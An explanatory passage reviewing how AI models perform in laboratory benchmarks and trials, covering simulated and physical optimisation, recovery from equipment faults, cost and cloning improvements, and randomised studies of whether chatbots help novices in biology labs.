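| Reach a target without breaking a safety limit (simulated) | No model passed |

The task with spectra is the closest to BioBasicsBench. In it, the model estimates a molecule's acidity constants, or pKa values. Each is the pH at which half of the molecules have given up a particular hydrogen ion, and some molecules have several such constants. Some runs failed because the model's estimate was off, and others because it reported the wrong number of constants. A model that reports the wrong number has misunderstood how the molecule behaves, even if it read the curve carefully.

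GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on optimisation in simulation and 16.46 on optimisation with real equipment. Most models did better in simulation. The gap is a strong reason not to judge a laboratory agent by simulated results alone, though the model may not be the cause of all of it.

Noise alone can make a strict standard very hard to meet. Three numbers are enough to describe a colour. Suppose a recipe is exactly right, but random errors in pipetting and measurement shift each of the three numbers with standard deviation $s$. If the measured colour has to land within a distance $t$ of the target, the chance of success is

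$$P\left(\chi^2_3 < \frac{t^2}{s^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. If $t$ is twice $s$, the perfect recipe passes about 74% of the time. If $t$ equals $s$, it passes only 20% of the time, and no model could do better in a single attempt. Running a known good recipe fifty times would show how much room the equipment leaves. The difference between Sydney and Singapore on the four-ingredient task suggests that local conditions matter a good deal.

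Most optimisation runs also had only 12 rounds. With a fixed total volume, a four-ingredient recipe has three proportions to set, and an eight-ingredient recipe has seven. A model that tests one starting recipe and then changes each proportion once uses 4 rounds in the first case and 8 in the second. With eight ingredients, that leaves only 4 rounds to improve the recipe using the results.

A language model did better on a similar task in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026). An automated system mixed dyes to match a target absorbance spectrum, which records how much light a liquid absorbs at each wavelength. The system ran six campaigns of 48 experiments without human intervention. The language model reached the target in fewer experiments than Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that picks each new experiment by fitting a statistical model to the results so far.

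Six campaigns is a small sample for comparing two methods, and the task is simple. In Feng's simulated greenhouse, low-cost language models did worse than Bayesian optimisation. Still, the dye result shows that a language model can make progress with real, noisy measurements when it has enough attempts.

### When the equipment changes without warning

In some AISLE runs, the team introduced a pipetting error partway through without telling the model. Twelve of the 20 runs in which the error took effect returned to the target range. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery rate is wide, from about 36% to 81%.

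Suppose a model is aiming for an absorbance of 0.50, which takes 100 microlitres of dye, and the pipette then starts to deliver 10% too little. Ordering 100 microlitres now gives 0.45, so to recover, the model has to order 111. If it averages six old readings with two new ones, it gets 0.4875 and orders about 103 microlitres, which gives only 0.46. Each new reading brings the average closer to the true value, but the model may run out of rounds first.

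Claude made roughly this mistake when it kept mixing old and new data, and it got back to the target only in its last round. Kimi, another model, also found that its results no longer agreed, but it attributed this to instability or noise and never recovered.

Noise can be a reasonable explanation for a drop between readings. If single readings have a standard deviation of $s$, two readings of an unchanged recipe will differ by less than about $2.8s$ in 95% of cases. A drop from 0.50 to 0.45 is therefore a clear sign that something has changed if $s$ = 0.01, but not if $s$ = 0.03. A model can estimate $s$ only by repeating recipes, which uses up rounds it could have used to look for a better recipe.

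Gemini scored best on physical optimisation but did not recover in any of its three disturbed runs, possibly because it relies too heavily on its earlier results. But a model with a 60% chance of recovering would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time, so one such result among seven models isn't very surprising.

The safety test ran in simulation, and the team told the models beforehand which results were off limits. A run passed only if it reached the target without entering a forbidden region. In one run, GLM predicted that a new recipe would have a colour difference of about 1.02 and stay out of the forbidden region. In the simulation, the difference was about 1.97 and the recipe entered the forbidden region. GLM then predicted that its next recipe would be safe, but that one also entered the forbidden region, and the run ended.

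GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 on simulated optimisation and 24.98 on safety. An agent can learn from a bad recipe when optimising, but under a safety limit the first bad recipe already counts as a failure. A cautious agent would leave a margin for error in its predictions, especially after one had just been wrong.

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 41.19, among the models that completed all the physical tests, but no model led in all four areas that AISLE measures. To find out whether skill at reading data carries over to real experiments, someone would have to run the same models on BioBasicsBench and AISLE's physical tasks and compare the rankings. Claude and Kimi both detected the changed readings but neither responded well, which is some reason to doubt that the skill carries over.

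### Two successes with a number to improve

GPT-5 has contributed to two substantial improvements in real laboratory procedures. One came from a cloning study that OpenAI conducted with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes how GPT-5 suggested changes to a protocol, scientists carried them out, and GPT-5 used their results to suggest further changes. OpenAI reported that this process led to a 79-fold gain in cloning efficiency.

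Because people did the bench work, the study doesn't show how GPT-5 would have handled faulty equipment. A scientist who sees a bubble in a pipette tip repeats the step without needing to report the problem to the model.

The practical value of a 79-fold gain depends on the job. A laboratory that needs one correct colony and already gets 50 has little use for 4,000. The gain matters much more to a laboratory that wants thousands of different enzyme variants, each in its own colony, or has very little DNA to start with. The value also depends on the baseline. If another laboratory's usual protocol were already 20 times as efficient as the baseline, the improved protocol would be only about four times as efficient as that laboratory's own.

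The second study, OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), reports a 40% reduction in production cost. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell components, without living cells, and its cost depends on what goes into the mixture. OpenAI worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, which designs and installs robot-run laboratories, according to Scientific American. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures.

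A 40% cut means that the same budget buys about 67% more protein. DeepTech深科技 notes that the cut is relative to the previous best baseline, under the study's conditions. A company would need to check that the new mixture also works for its own proteins and in larger volumes.

The study included about nine times as many tests as AISLE had experiments in total, so it is hard to know how much of the result is due to GPT-5 and how much to the robots. Giving a conventional optimisation program the same machines and the same number of tests would help to separate the two, much as the dye study did on a small scale.

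Both projects were much easier because they had a clear numerical target. The number of colonies or the cost of a given amount of protein is enough to rank any two recipes. GPT-5 could be wrong about why a recipe worked and still keep it, because the measurements showed it was better. A poor suggestion wasted only one test.

A measured improvement can still be misleading. If 6,000 mixtures were all equally good and each measurement had a random error of 5%, the luckiest would appear about 19% better than average. Errors of that size couldn't explain a 40% saving, but they are a reason why a laboratory should retest its best recipe in fresh reactions. In cloning, a higher colony count is worthless if the extra colonies carry empty plasmids.

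Many everyday questions have no such target. A technician who wants to know why a new enzyme is inactive has to decide whether the protein failed to fold, the DNA was wrong or the assay didn't work. Each possibility calls for a different experiment, and the technician can't rank them with a single measurement. These questions require much more of the judgement that BioBasicsBench tests than the search for a cheaper mixture does.

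### Novices with a chatbot at the bench

In most laboratories, people do the bench work and a model can only advise them. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps less in the laboratory.

Benchmark results had suggested that the advice should be good. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a researcher recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The researcher then worked with Active Site, a research organisation, to find out whether models of that generation could help beginners do laboratory work.

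*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting randomised trial. Its 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of the day, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks, which ranged from basic pipetting to growing cells and cloning DNA. Together, the tasks modelled the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. Participants worked alone, without a protocol or a teacher.

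The trial's main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the two success rates has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

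AI users did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

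Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the team deliberately made the conditions very challenging, and interprets the result as some evidence against a large effect, with signs of a modest one. That interpretation seems fair for beginners working alone with 2025 models. A trained technician asking about one odd gel is in a very different position, because they can describe the experiment properly and recognise a bad answer.

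About 60% of the AI users uploaded images for a model to analyse, which is close to what BioBasicsBench tests. In the cell-growing task, people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed. But people whose cells were dying had more reason to ask for help, so this doesn't prove that the image advice was useless. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. A video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

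*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to get *E. coli* to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four.

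After a second attempt, the reported totals were four of five and three of five. The internet group's total of three is doubtful, because the text describes only one additional success in that group, which would make two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot can't show how people would have done on their own.

The observations from the pilot are more useful than its totals. In an earlier version of the study, a ChatGPT model that could also handle audio and video often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. It gave confident instructions for unfamiliar equipment. This was a failure to use context, much like Astra's with the colony gel. Text answers from o1 seemed to solve the problem, but participants said the answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

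### How much of the problem was bad advice

Novices can fail at lab work because they lack manual skill or because the advice they get is wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the records of the Active Site trial to separate these two causes. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they looked closely at the cloning task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. A model can help with these choices without seeing the laboratory.

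In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct plasmid, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues used the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person combined in the last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task | AI users |
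|---|---|
| In the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Made the correct plasmid | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% success rate based on the original count of 56.

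If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who had one, about 25 would have made the plasmid instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Good advice could have helped a lot, but 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable plan, so lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle.

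In the transcripts, the models frequently gave wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues had also found that they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some of the bad plans may still not have been the models' fault, since people can misunderstand good advice or ask poor questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

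This makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to current models. It doesn't show how large the benefit is now, because better answers to the same questions may not lead to more finished experiments. A new trial could measure the current benefit directly, and would be more informative if it recorded whether the plan or the bench work caused each failure.

### Legitimate and harmful uses

The same advice can help someone make a medicine or cause harm, because much of the basic work is the same. It may be impossible to tell from a photograph of a gel what the person intends to do next. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its pilot showed ways AI can raise novices' skills for both beneficial and potentially malicious purposes.

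This is why the Active Site trial used tasks that model the production of a virus. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether high benchmark scores meant that beginners could acquire dangerous skills, and they found at most a modest benefit from the models of 2025. The models' advice has improved since then, which helps students learning to clone DNA but also makes the trial's result less reassuring.

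BioBasicsBench measures how well an agent reads routine data on its own. The risk depends on how much more a person can do with the agent's help, so the benchmark can't show how large it is. Experienced scientists may benefit more than beginners because they can put good advice into practice, or less because they already know most of it. A trial with both groups would help laboratories decide where an AI assistant is worth having and help people who assess misuse judge whose abilities the assistant increases most.
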